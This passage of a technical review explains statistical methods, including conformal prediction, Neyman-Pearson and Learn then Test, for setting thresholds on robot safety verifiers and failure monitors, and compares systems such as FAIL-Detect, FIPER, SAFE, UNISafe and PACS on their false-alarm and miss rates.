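Neyman-Pearson classification is the branch of statistics that keeps one kind of error below a ceiling and then makes the other kind as rare as possible. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) proposes what it calls an umbrella algorithm, because it works with any classifier that produces a score. Applied to a verifier, the algorithm sorts the held-out unsafe scores, as the rank rule does, but chooses $k$ differently. Let $\gamma$ be the acceptable chance of ending up with a threshold whose true false-accept rate exceeds $\delta$. The algorithm takes the largest $k$ for which

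$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{j}\delta^j(1-\delta)^{n-j} \le \gamma.$$

The left side is the chance that fewer than $k$ of the $n$ calibration actions fall among the lowest-scoring fraction $\delta$ of all unsafe actions, which would make the threshold too high. With 598 unsafe actions, a 2% ceiling and a $\gamma$ of 5%, the largest $k$ is 7, so the threshold would be the 7th smallest score instead of the 11th. If even $k = 1$ fails the test, there are too few calibration actions to set a threshold. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that this minimum applies only to held-out examples of the class whose errors have the ceiling, and that the training set can be any size. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) derives the same kind of guarantee from conformal prediction, also using the binomial distribution.

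*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns the choice of threshold into a series of hypothesis tests. The developers list candidate thresholds in advance. For each one, they test the hypothesis that its true error rate is above the ceiling. They use the calibration data to compute a p-value, the chance of seeing so few errors if the hypothesis were true, and keep the thresholds whose p-values are small enough to reject it.

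Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so the method needs a correction. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing, which is usually better, starts with the most cautious threshold, tests each one at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure.

Suppose a developer has 300 independent unsafe actions and wants a false-accept rate of at most 2%. A threshold that accepts none of the 300 has a p-value of 0.0023. Looser thresholds that accept one and two actions have p-values of 0.017 and 0.060. Fixed-sequence testing at the 0.05 level stops at 0.060 and certifies the threshold that accepts one. Bonferroni over 20 candidate thresholds requires a p-value of at most 0.0025, so it certifies only thresholds that accept none. With 50 candidates, the cutoff falls to 0.001 and no threshold passes.

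For a plain false-accept rate, fixed-sequence testing and the umbrella algorithm give nearly the same threshold. Learn then Test is worth the extra work when the error rate can rise as the threshold gets stricter. One such rate is the unsafe share of executed actions, which Singh and colleagues try to bound. If a stricter threshold cuts executed actions from 1,000 to 500 and unsafe ones from 10 to 9, the unsafe share rises from 1% to 1.8%. Learn then Test can also keep several error rates below separate limits at once. If no threshold passes, it returns none.

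### Conformal risk control and graded harm

The rank rule treats a scuffed table and a crushed hand alike, since each is one unsafe action. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend it to losses of different sizes. Let $L_i(t)$ be the loss from calibration example $i$ if the threshold is $t$, let $B$ be the largest possible loss, and let $\hat R(t)$ be the average of the $n$ calibration losses. The rule picks the highest threshold for which

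$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(t) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \delta,$$

and the expected loss on a new example is then at most $\delta$. The second term sets aside room for the new example as though it would cause the worst possible loss. If the loss is 1 for an accepted unsafe action and 0 for a refused one, the formula reduces to the rank rule. With 49 unsafe actions and a 2% target, the second term is 1/50 and uses up the whole allowance, so the robot may not accept any of the 49.

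Without that term, the bound fails. Suppose a developer has 50 unsafe actions and raises the threshold as far as possible while still accepting only one of them. The measured rate is 2%, but the average true rate is 2/51, or 3.9%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) attributes this kind of failure to chance fluctuations in the measured loss.

The guarantee again holds only on average over calibration sets. In a test on medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues aimed to miss at most 10% of polyp pixels and calibrated on 1,000 images. Over 1,000 random splits, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it must have exceeded 10% in many splits. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) contrasts this method with risk-controlling prediction sets, which use an upper confidence limit on the expected loss to give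 a guarantee that holds with a stated confidence.

Graded losses make the choice of weights important. If a crushed hand counts as 1 and a scuff as 0.1, a robot whose unsafe proposals are all scuffs could accept 20% of them and still have an average loss of 0.02. Conformal risk control also requires that the loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to $B$, whatever the target. They suggest replacing the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that or any stricter threshold, which restores the guarantee but is useful only if the original loss nearly met the condition. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) finds that the original procedure can still work when developers choose from a limited grid of thresholds, if the calibration set is large enough relative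 to the grid.

| Method | What it bounds | Kind of bound | Fewest unsafe actions for 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal rank rule | False-accept rate | Average over calibration sets | 49 |
| Conformal risk control | Average loss, if caution never raises it | Average over calibration sets | 49, if the largest loss is 1 |
| Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm | False-accept rate | Stated confidence in the chosen threshold | 149 at 95% |
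| Learn then Test | Any error rate with a valid p-value | Stated confidence in the chosen threshold | 149 at 95%, for the false-accept rate |

### Warning systems for cars, grippers and quadcopters

Luo and colleagues tested the rank rule on recorded driving data. An existing model predicted where nearby traffic would go, and the system warned the driver if the predicted distance to another vehicle was too small. A situation counted as unsafe if the true distance later fell below a limit. On the nuScenes dataset, with 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration, the miss rate stayed within its bound on average over 100 random splits, and false alarms were well below 1%. Deleting safe examples to make unsafe ones more common did not substantially change the results.

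In the grasping test, "unsafe" meant that a gripper would fail to pick up a simulated object. With a 5% target, the system missed 5% of the failures and raised false alarms on 11% of successful grasps. With a 10% target, it missed 10% of the failures and raised false alarms on 4% of successful grasps.

Luo and colleagues also measured how much the miss rate varied between splits of a second driving dataset, with about 50 unsafe calibration examples. They call the variation very low and conclude that users need not worry much about failures that cluster together. The variances are about what independent errors would produce. But at a 2% target, the variance of 0.00096 corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points, which is larger than the target itself. Some of that spread comes from the small test sets. The rest comes from which examples happen to be in the calibration set,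 and it affects a developer who calibrates once on 50 examples.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for cases with very few failures. A person watches simulated runs and stops any that become unsafe, and the system records the state at that moment. A new state's score is its distance from the nearest recorded safe state minus its distance from the nearest recorded unsafe one, so a higher score again means more danger.

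Their method scores each recorded unsafe state against the other unsafe states and applies the rank rule to those scores, so it needs no separate calibration set of unsafe examples. Strictly, exchangeability would require comparing each recorded state with the new state too. That comparison could only make the recorded states look more unsafe, so omitting it can only lower the threshold, and the bound still holds. With 25 unsafe runs, the smallest target the method can enforce is 1/26, or 3.8%. To calibrate a random forest on the same data, Feldman and colleagues had to set aside 10 of the 25 runs, which raised the smallest target to 9.1%. Once they weighted the two classes equally, the forest handled the trade-off between misses and false alarms about as well as their method did.

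The bound also holds for a whole run, even though neighbouring states in a run are far from independent. If the system raises no alert during an unsafe run, it raises none at the final, unsafe state, so missing the whole run is no more likely than missing that one state. If a fraction $\beta$ of runs become unsafe, the chance that a run becomes unsafe without warning is at most $\delta\beta$.

The first test used 25 simulated quadcopter flights that ended in collisions with obstacles the controller didn't know about. The simulator labelled these flights automatically. Over 20 repetitions with 500 test flights, the share of flights that crashed without an alert stayed within $\delta\beta$. Another test used human labels for a quadcopter that steered through a gate by camera. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45. With 30 of the stopped flights used for fitting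 and calibration, the average miss rate stayed below its target for each way of compressing the images. Simple statistical compression produced fewer false alarms than either a neural network trained on the same small dataset or CLIP, a large pretrained image model.

The quadcopter can still crash after an alert. When an alert switched the simulated quadcopter to a backup controller, collisions fell from 52% to 14% of 50 flights at a $\delta$ of 10%. The product $\delta\beta$ is 5.2%, so some of the seven collisions probably happened after an alert, where the bound doesn't apply. Feldman and colleagues report that the collision rate came close to $\delta\beta$ over larger sets of flights, and they describe it as a heuristic guarantee. A researcher had also flagged 52 of 100 simulated runs as unsafe. For flights with a real quadcopter, the team wanted at most 5% unsafe runs, so they set $\delta$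 to 0.05/0.52, or 9.6%. In 30 flights, the modified controller flew higher above a table and stopped flying through a ladder.

### The same false-accept rate, with twice the refusals

Mootz and colleagues studied how the verifier's input affects what must be given up to meet a fixed bound. In their simulation, a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The planner relies on a world model, a network that compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how the latent will change. The ball's position and speed come from simulated motion sensors, but the block appears only in the 64-by-64-pixel camera images. A safety filter checks each action, which consists of five pushes. If the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes.

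A hazard is any action that makes the ball hit the block or a wall, either while the planner is pushing the ball or while the ball brakes afterwards. The data came from random actions in 3,000 episodes, and 16.8% of the actions were hazards. Mootz and colleagues trained the same small classifier separately on latents from three models: a world model trained without safety labels, a world model that also learned to predict the labels, and a separate encoder trained only on the labels. They calibrated each classifier with the rank rule at 2%, using one hazard from each of 598 episodes, and averaged the results over 200 random draws of those hazards.

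| Latent | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model, no safety labels | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards, as the theory predicts. The two figures of 2.1% are within sampling error. But the filters on the two world-model latents rejected about twice as many safe actions as the one on the separate encoder.

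The overlap column measures how badly a latent mixes safe actions with hazards. Mootz and colleagues sorted the latents into 100 clusters and the actions into 9 bins, with each combination of cluster and bin forming a cell. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. Suppose one cell has 50 safe actions and no hazards, a second has 30 safe actions and one hazard, and a third has 20 safe actions and ten hazards. The overlap is 50%, because the second and third cells hold 50 of the 100 safe actions.

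The overlap is also the smallest share of safe actions that a filter can refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard. Such a filter must refuse every cell that contains a recorded hazard, and the overlap is the share of safe actions in those cells. A filter that refuses only those cells reaches this minimum.

A trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell, and a 2% target lets it accept a few hazards, so the first filter refused 30% of safe actions rather than 96%. The overlap depends on cell size. With 200 clusters instead of 100, it fell to 84–86% for the first latent and 37% for the separate encoder. The overlap is useful for comparing latents at the same resolution, but it doesn't predict how often a finished filter will refuse actions.

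Poor information caused some of the refusals, but the classifier's training evidently mattered too. Even a classifier that received the exact positions of the ball and the block from the simulator refused 25.9% of safe actions at the 2% level, more than the classifier on the separate encoder did.

Stricter targets widened the gap between the filters. At a target of 0.2%, close to the smallest that 598 hazards can support, the filter on the separate encoder refused 28% of safe actions and the other two refused 64% to 67%. At 20%, all three refused about 4%. Requiring 95% confidence in the 2% target would have meant using the 7th smallest score instead of the 11th as the threshold. That score lies between the thresholds for the 1% and 2% targets, where the filter on the separate encoder refused 20.5% and 16.1% of safe actions, so the requirement would have added at most about four percentage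 points to its refusals.

Mootz and colleagues then let the planner choose the actions. Without a filter, it reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block. With the filter on the separate encoder, it also reached 72% of the goals, and 6% of episodes ended against a wall and 1% against the block. With the filter on the first latent, it reached only 39% of the goals, and 1% of episodes ended against a wall and 3% against the block. Part of that filter's low contact rate comes from stopping the ball, which happened in 61% of the episodes with a reachable goal. Each filter was tested in only 150 episodes, so 1% is one or two contacts. The calibration used random actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending the bound to a planner's proposed actions for future work.

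### Bounds for each kind of hazard

The first filter accepted 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of block hazards, so block hazards made up at most about 12% of the total. The verifier caught nearly all of the wall hazards, which lowered the overall rate. A verifier could accept every instance of a hazard that makes up 1% of unsafe actions, and this would add only one percentage point to its overall false-accept rate.

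Mootz and colleagues used 600 pairs of scenes to trace the problem to the latent. Each pair had the same ball, goal and action, but the block was in a different place, which made the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The first filter gave the two scenes almost identical scores. It refused the action in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted it in both in the other 116. The block was visible in the camera images, but the world model had dropped it from the latent. The filter on the separate encoder classified both scenes correctly in 86% of the pairs.

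Group-wise calibration, also known as Mondrian calibration, replaces the overall bound with one for each group. The developers divide the calibration examples into groups and apply the rank rule within each to set its threshold. *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) explains that the bound then holds for each group, as long as the examples within it are exchangeable. Different groups may use different scores. Luo and colleagues point out that calibrating on unsafe actions alone is a simple case of this method, with "unsafe" as the group.

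The robot has to identify an action's group before it can pick the threshold. It may be able to detect that it is handling glass or working in a particular room, but it can't identify which actions are about to become block hazards, since the verifier is there to predict those. When the group can't be identified, the robot can use the lowest of the groups' thresholds for every action. Each group's false-accept rate then stays within its bound, but more safe actions fail the check. Feldman and colleagues propose the same approach for two people who disagree about what is unsafe. Their system learns a warning region from each person's labels and raises an alert in either region.

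Group-wise calibration can't restore information that is missing from the latent. In the first latent, a push towards the block looks the same as a push through open space, so a threshold low enough to catch 98% of block hazards would probably refuse most safe pushes too. A better encoder would help more here than another threshold.

A threshold set from held-out unsafe actions is also reliable only for the groups included in the collected data. Feldman and colleagues tested this with a quadcopter that could hit pillars on either side of a room, using a 5% target miss rate and 25 unsafe runs. When a quarter or a half of the starting positions in the collected data were on one side, the miss rate stayed near 5% however often the test flights started there. When the collected data had no starting positions on that side, the miss rate rose sharply as test flights from there became more common.

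The main drawback of setting a threshold for each group is the amount of data required, because every group needs its own minimum number of unsafe actions. With a 2% target, ten groups need at least 490 unsafe actions in total for average bounds, and 1,490 for 95% confidence in each group separately. For 95% confidence that all ten thresholds are good at once, a Bonferroni correction raises the minimum to 263 per group, or 2,630 in total. Some groups are also rarer than others in naturally collected data. If one kind of hazard makes up 1% of unsafe actions, developers need to collect about 4,900 unsafe actions to find 49 examples of it. They can avoid most of that work by staging the rare hazard, since the groups need not appear in their natural proportions. However, the staged examples must resemble the real ones, or the bound for that group no longer applies.

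## Setting the threshold from successful runs alone

Many developers have no recorded unsafe actions, and collecting them can be dangerous. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) argue in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that provoking failures would endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that robots can fail in too many ways for anyone to label them all. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* that even one policy can fail in many ways on one simple task, putting a square onto a peg. In some runs the square slipped out of the gripper, either early or late. In others it ended up on the peg at one of three different tilts, or never left the table. A detector trained only on the slips might not recognise a tilted square as a failure.

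Successful runs, by contrast, accumulate as a working robot does its job, and a few can be enough. Römer and colleagues used 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. A monitor can learn from successful runs what is normal and stop the robot when a new run deviates. Nobody has to list the hazards in advance, so the monitor could in principle react to broken glass even if nobody had thought to label it.

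Most monitors of this kind track a whole run instead of comparing candidate actions, so their developers measure the false-alarm rate as the share of successful runs with at least one alarm.

### A threshold that changes during the task

A score that is normal while the robot grips an object may be alarming while it is still reaching for it. Functional conformal prediction uses the score curves of successful runs to build a threshold that varies over time. The developers choose a tolerable false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and then take these steps:

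1. Split the successful runs into two groups and compute the score $s_i(t)$ of each run $i$ at each moment $t$.
2. Average the curves in the first group to get a normal curve, $\mu(t)$.
3. For each of the $m$ runs in the second group, find the furthest that its score rises above the normal curve:
$$R_i = \max_t \frac{s_i(t)-\mu(t)}{w(t)}.$$
The function $w(t)$, fixed beforehand, can make the band wider at some moments than at others.
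4. Sort the $m$ values and let $k$ be the $\lceil (1-\alpha)(m+1)\rceil$-th smallest.
5. Raise an alarm whenever the score of a new run exceeds $\mu(t)+k\,w(t)$.

Suppose the normal score is 4 during the reach and 10 during the grasp, $w$ is always 1, and $k$ is 3. The threshold is then 7 during the reach and 13 during the grasp, so a score of 9 stops the robot during the reach but not during the grasp.

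The proof applies the rank argument for unsafe actions to successful runs. A new successful run sets off an alarm only if its $R$ exceeds $k$, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$ if the run is exchangeable with the $m$ runs in the second group. The bound holds even though neighbouring moments in a run are far from independent, because taking the maximum reduces each run to a single number. A 5% bound requires at least 19 runs in the second group.

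Römer and colleagues measure deviations in both directions, so a run with unusually low scores also widens the band. The bound still holds, but the monitor becomes less sensitive. They also tried a constant threshold based on the highest score in each run, which carries the same guarantee. They tried a separate cutoff for each moment too, but this loses the guarantee because a run has many chances to exceed a cutoff. If each of 50 moments had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 92% of successful runs would trigger at least one. Real moments are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

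### Unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions

Xu and colleagues' system, FAIL-Detect, combines such a band with any score that developers can learn from successes. In their tests, logpZO performed best overall. To compute it, they train a network to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise centred on zero. The network tends to map unfamiliar observations far from zero, and the score is the squared distance from zero.

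FAIL-Detect was tested on four simulated tasks from the Robomimic benchmark and on two tasks for a pair of real Franka arms, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. To create unfamiliar conditions, the researchers raised the simulated camera by 10 cm in the middle of a run, crumpled the real towel and added a distracting object, or swapped the cleaning towel for one of a new colour. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs caught and the share of successful runs that set off no alarm. Guessing would give 50%. Balanced accuracy averaged about 75% in simulation and 74% on the real arms. If 5% of successful runs had set off alarms, a balanced accuracy of 75% would mean that the monitor caught only 55% of failures. Both averages use whichever of the method's scores did best in each setting, so a developer who had to pick one score in advance should expect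 lower accuracy.

FAIL-Detect is better suited to stopping a run than to checking an action. Its logpZO score depends only on the observation, so every candidate action at a given moment gets the same score. In the peg task, the score jumped as the gripper lost hold of the square, and by then it was too late to refuse the action that loosened the grip.

FIPER, a system by Römer and colleagues, adds a second signal, taken from the policy's actions. The first signal again measures how unfamiliar the observation is, this time using random network distillation. In this method, one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another, which has fixed random weights, on observations from successful runs. The two networks' outputs are close on familiar observations and usually differ more on unfamiliar ones, so the distance between them is the score.

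The second signal measures how undecided the policy is. FIPER samples a batch of action chunks for the same observation, divides the space of gripper positions into cells, and counts how many samples fall into each cell at each future step. If a share $p_c$ of the samples falls into cell $c$, the entropy for that step is

$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

and the score is the sum over all steps in the chunk. Suppose half the samples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. The entropy is then 1 bit, however far apart the two routes are. If the samples scatter evenly over 16 cells, it is 4 bits. Variance would be a worse measure, because it would treat a clean choice between two good routes as great uncertainty.

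FIPER sums each signal over a short window and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. A false alarm requires both to do so during a successful run, so the bound on either signal's false-alarm rate also holds for the pair. However, FIPER misses any failure that only one signal detects.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking them and pushing a T-shaped object) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). The results depended heavily on the kind of threshold:

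| Threshold | Bound on false alarms | Failed runs caught | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional band | Yes | 72% | 16% |
| Constant | Yes | 59% | 13% |
| Separate cutoff for each moment | No | 91% | 35% |

The functional band and the separate cutoffs have the same balanced accuracy, 78%, but the band misses 28% of failures while the cutoffs miss only 9%. Römer and colleagues used the separate cutoffs for their main results because these gave the best mix of accuracy and early warning. When they let either signal raise the alarm, the band caught 98% of failures but also stopped 82% of successful runs.

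The band stopped 16% of successful runs, which is also well above the average false-alarm target of 5.5% (the results average over targets from 1% to 10%). The deliberately altered scenes in many of the test runs, which the bound doesn't cover, probably explain much of the gap. Römer and colleagues also trained the novelty detector on the same runs they used for calibration, although they note that a strict proof needs separate sets. Ten successful runs can't support a bound below 1/11, or 9.1%, even if all ten are used for calibration.

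### Learning from failures but calibrating on successes

A monitor can also learn its score from both failed and successful runs, and still set its threshold from successes alone. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) did this in *SAFE*. They consider it too restrictive to treat every unfamiliar scene as a failure, because VLA policies are supposed to handle new tasks. They trained a small network on the policy's internal features, using successful and failed runs from several tasks, and then built the functional band from successful runs alone.

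Gu and colleagues tested SAFE with three VLA policies, OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, on LIBERO-10 and SimplerEnv, a second set of simulated tasks, and held some tasks out of training. On the held-out tasks, the simpler of their two networks had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for the logpZO score, even though they had adapted logpZO to learn from failures too. They also collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks on a real Franka arm, where the same network again had the highest AUROC. They computed the band from tasks seen in training, so its false-alarm bound doesn't extend to the held-out ones.

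SAFE's training labels every moment of a failed run as a failure. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, instead went through runs frame by frame and marked when each one first went wrong. To save labour, they first trained their detector on rough signs of trouble in the policy's actions, such as freezing or wild swings, and then used the detailed labels for only 15% of the runs, those on which the detector was least certain. They trained on three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested on the other seven. These are the AUROCs on the seven unfamiliar tasks for telling failed runs from successful ones, with the simpler network in both systems:

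| Policy | FailureSpot | SAFE | logpZO |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| π0-FAST | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| OpenVLA | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Detailed labels helped a lot with π0, but with OpenVLA all three detectors performed close to chance. FailureSpot also sets its threshold from successful runs on familiar tasks, so better labels improve the ranking but don't bound missed failures.

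### Treating unpredictable outcomes as unsafe

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes UNISafe, which checks the predicted result of an action. Like the maze planner of Mootz and colleagues, it uses a world model to predict how the scene will change. Such a model can be badly wrong about situations missing from its training data. In one example, a simulated car drove into a danger zone absent from that data, and the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

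To find such cases, Seo and colleagues train several networks on the same data to predict the next latent. The networks tend to disagree where they had little data. Each network also estimates how random the outcome is, and UNISafe removes this randomness from the disagreement so that a merely noisy outcome doesn't count as unfamiliar. If the remaining disagreement exceeds a threshold, UNISafe treats the transition as a failure. A classifier trained on labelled failures covers the known hazards. UNISafe then learns whether the robot can still avoid both kinds of failure after a proposed action. If it can't, a backup policy takes over.

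Seo and colleagues set the threshold using runs that resemble the training data. They take a high percentile of the disagreement within each run, so that a few noisy moments don't count, and then apply the rank rule across runs. With a chosen probability, the disagreement in a new run of the same kind will stay below the threshold for at least a chosen share of the run. This guarantee applies whether or not the run is safe, because the training data included failures in all but the first of their experiments.

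They first tested UNISafe on a simulated car that had to stay inside a corridor. All 1,000 training runs stayed inside, so every hazard was unfamiliar by design, which is the most favourable case for this approach. They then moved the threshold up and down to see how much the calibration mattered:

| Threshold | Safe states judged unsafe | Unsafe states judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 lower | 15% | 4% |
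| Calibrated | 7% | 5% |
| 0.3 higher | 2% | 57% |

The calibrated threshold worked well, but the guarantee, which limits only false alarms, doesn't ensure its low miss rate. Raising a threshold never increases false alarms, so the highest of the three thresholds satisfies the same bound, even though it misses more than half of the unsafe states.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues compared several filters from 1,000 random starting positions:

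| Filter | Treated as unsafe | Failed | Ran out of time | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| SafeOnly | Anything unlike successful runs | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| LatentSafe | Labelled failures | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | Labelled failures and unpredictable transitions | 20% | 8% | 38% |

SafeOnly comes closest to learning from success alone, and it prevented about a third of the failures. UNISafe prevented about half, but it needed labelled failures. Both completed the task safely about equally often (71% and 72%), so nearly all of UNISafe's advantage came from turning failures into timeouts, which is worthwhile if the block is fragile.

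A real Franka arm had to remove a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The 720 training runs included 90 failures. Seo and colleagues replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had fallen, and the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with LatentSafe. Since every replayed run had ended in a collapse, this test measures missed hazards but not needless interventions. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and encounters no unknown disturbances or visual distractions while it works.

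### The same 5% bound, with 10% or 70% of unsafe actions missed

FAIL-Detect, SAFE and FIPER guarantee that a new successful run, from the same conditions as the calibration runs, has at most an $\alpha$ chance of setting off an alarm. As with the rank rule for unsafe actions, this bound holds on average over possible calibration sets. It doesn't limit how often the monitor misses a failure. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that FIPER's guarantee covers recognising "successes as such, not failures", and that a guarantee for failures would require failure data.

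Suppose two monitors give safe actions the same scores, spread in a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1.64 refuses 5% of safe actions in both cases. Unsafe actions have the same spread but average 2.93 on monitor A and only 1.12 on monitor B. If the policy proposes 2,000 safe actions and 200 unsafe ones, the expected results are:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
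| Safe actions refused | 100 of 2,000 = 5% | 100 of 2,000 = 5% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 20 of 200 = 10% | 140 of 200 = 70% |
| Unsafe share of executed actions | 20 of 1,920 ≈ 1.0% | 140 of 2,040 ≈ 6.9% |

A developer who has only safe actions sees identical data from the two monitors and sets the same threshold for both. With more safe actions, the developer could estimate the 1.64 threshold more precisely but still couldn't tell which monitor is the bad one. A monitor that assigned scores at random would also meet the 5% bound, but it would accept 95% of unsafe actions.

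The 5% is the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. Gu and colleagues write that one can declare a failure "with nominal confidence $1-\alpha$" when a score leaves the band, which is easy to misread as the probability that the alarm is correct. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs fail and the monitor catches 6 of them. If it also stops 5% of the 990 successful runs, it raises about 50 false alarms, and only about 11% of all alarms are correct.

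### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

This approach can detect failures well in tests, even without a guarantee. FIPER caught 91% of failures with its most sensitive thresholds, and UNISafe recognised 95% of unsafe states in a region its training data never entered. A filter that relied only on labelled hazards would have had no basis for flagging those states.

These are strengths, but developers need failures to measure a detection rate. Gu and colleagues collected 390 failures on a real arm. If developers have that many representative failures, they can use some to set the threshold and get a bound on misses. If they have none, they can't know whether their monitor resembles A or B. Detection rates measured on other people's robots are only a rough guide, as FailureSpot's results for π0 and OpenVLA show.

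Novelty also causes false alarms. Some of Xu and colleagues' monitors, with bands calibrated in familiar conditions, flagged every successful run on the real arms after the towels were changed. They suggest that some of these alarms may have been justified, because the robot was often slow or jerky. Bands built from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but to collect those runs, developers must first let the robot operate there without a reliable monitor.

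The opposite error, missing a failure, is more dangerous because a robot can do harm in a familiar scene. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, point out that an unusual observation may be harmless, while a familiar one may immediately precede a failure. In their simulation, OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 episodes with unaltered images. FIPER would probably not flag a policy that reaches for the wrong cup in a familiar kitchen, since the observation is normal and the sampled actions agree.

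Mahato and Ren also show the limits of a percentile threshold. They trained a simple classifier on OpenVLA's internal activations to recognise the moments before a failure. When a black rectangle covered part of the image, the classifier ranked moments within failed runs with an AUROC of 0.972, although the test reused the tasks and starting positions from training. They set the warning threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with unaltered images, and it produced 3.32 separate warnings per run on those same images. Some warnings may have been justified, since not all of these runs succeed. But a 95th percentile taken over individual moments leaves 5% of them above the threshold, or 15 moments in a run of 300. Mahato and Ren call their threshold "a calibration rule, not a safety guarantee". A functional band is not a safety guarantee either, because it guarantees a limit on false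 alarms but not on missed hazards.

Successful runs can also include unsafe behavior, as *SafeVLA-Bench* showed with runs that succeeded while breaking rules. If a robot regularly presses too hard during successful runs, that force will fall within the normal band built from them. Developers can remove such runs from the calibration set, but someone then has to define what counts as a violation, which learning from success was supposed to make unnecessary.

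## Placing the safety guarantee outside the learned score

A threshold set from data becomes less reliable the more the robot's next scene differs from that data. Zhong and colleagues therefore make no safety claim for their learned score. Their model predicts the progress and risk of up to 16 candidate actions and ranks them. A fixed check, which they call a shield, removes every candidate that breaks a limit on geometry, speed or stopping distance. The robot then executes the best-ranked candidate that remains. An error in the learned model can change which permitted action the robot executes, but it can't make the robot execute one that the check rejects.

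A heavy penalty for predicted collisions wouldn't provide the same guarantee. Suppose the ranking subtracts 1,000 points times the predicted probability of a collision. If the model predicts a collision probability of 0.0001 for an action that is certain to hit something, the penalty is only 0.1 points, and slightly better progress can outweigh it. Zhong and colleagues argue that no finite penalty prevents this.

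### Checking a motion step by step

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, describe a check called PACS for robots that work next to moving people. It carries out step 1 once for each new batch of actions from the policy and can repeat steps 2 to 5 up to 1,000 times a second:

1. Turn the policy's next few actions into a timed path that the arm's joints can follow.
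2. Take the next short stretch of that path and add a braking motion that stops the arm without leaving the path.
3. Compute all the space the arm could occupy in that time, allowing for errors in following the path.
4. Compute all the space a nearby person or object could reach in the same time, given its measured position, its top speed and acceleration, and the sensor's error and delay.
5. If the arm would be at a standstill before the two spaces could overlap, carry out the next stretch. Otherwise, carry out the last braking motion that passed the check.

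If the arm starts in a safe state, it always has a braking motion that has already passed.

A one-dimensional version shows how the distances add up. Let $v$ be the arm's speed towards a person, $a$ its braking deceleration, $t$ the delay before braking starts, $u$ the person's top speed and $e$ the sensor error. The arm needs a clearance of at least

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + u\left(t + \frac{v}{a}\right) + e.$$

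The clearance is 70 cm for an arm moving at 1 m/s, if it brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.05 seconds, a person's hand can move at 2 m/s and the sensor error is 5 cm. At 0.25 m/s the clearance falls to 27 cm, so a slower robot can work much closer to people. These clearances are thresholds too, but developers can derive them from measured braking and sensor errors, without labelled unsafe actions.

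Zhong and colleagues' shield has eight conditions. The arm must not sweep through occupied space or hit itself, and it must respect limits on joint position, on speed and acceleration, on balance, on terrain and on forbidden areas. The robot must also still be able to stop safely after the part of the action it executes. Without this last condition, a robot could pass a collision check at every step and still end up moving too fast to stop. The shield takes 14 milliseconds on the robot's own computer, compared with a median of 590 for the whole decision, so it can keep working when the learned ranking arrives late.

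Other filters correct a dangerous action instead of refusing it. Many use a control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach the edge of the safe region. If the limit is twice the remaining distance per second, the arm may approach at 20 cm/s from 10 cm away, but only at 2 cm/s from 1 cm away. The filter makes the smallest change to the commanded motion that keeps it within this limit.

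### Fewer collisions, and usually some cost

Zhong and colleagues work for a robotics company, Guangdong Bifang Intelligent Control Technology, and tested their own design. They ran 600 simulated episodes of LIBERO's long tasks for each configuration:

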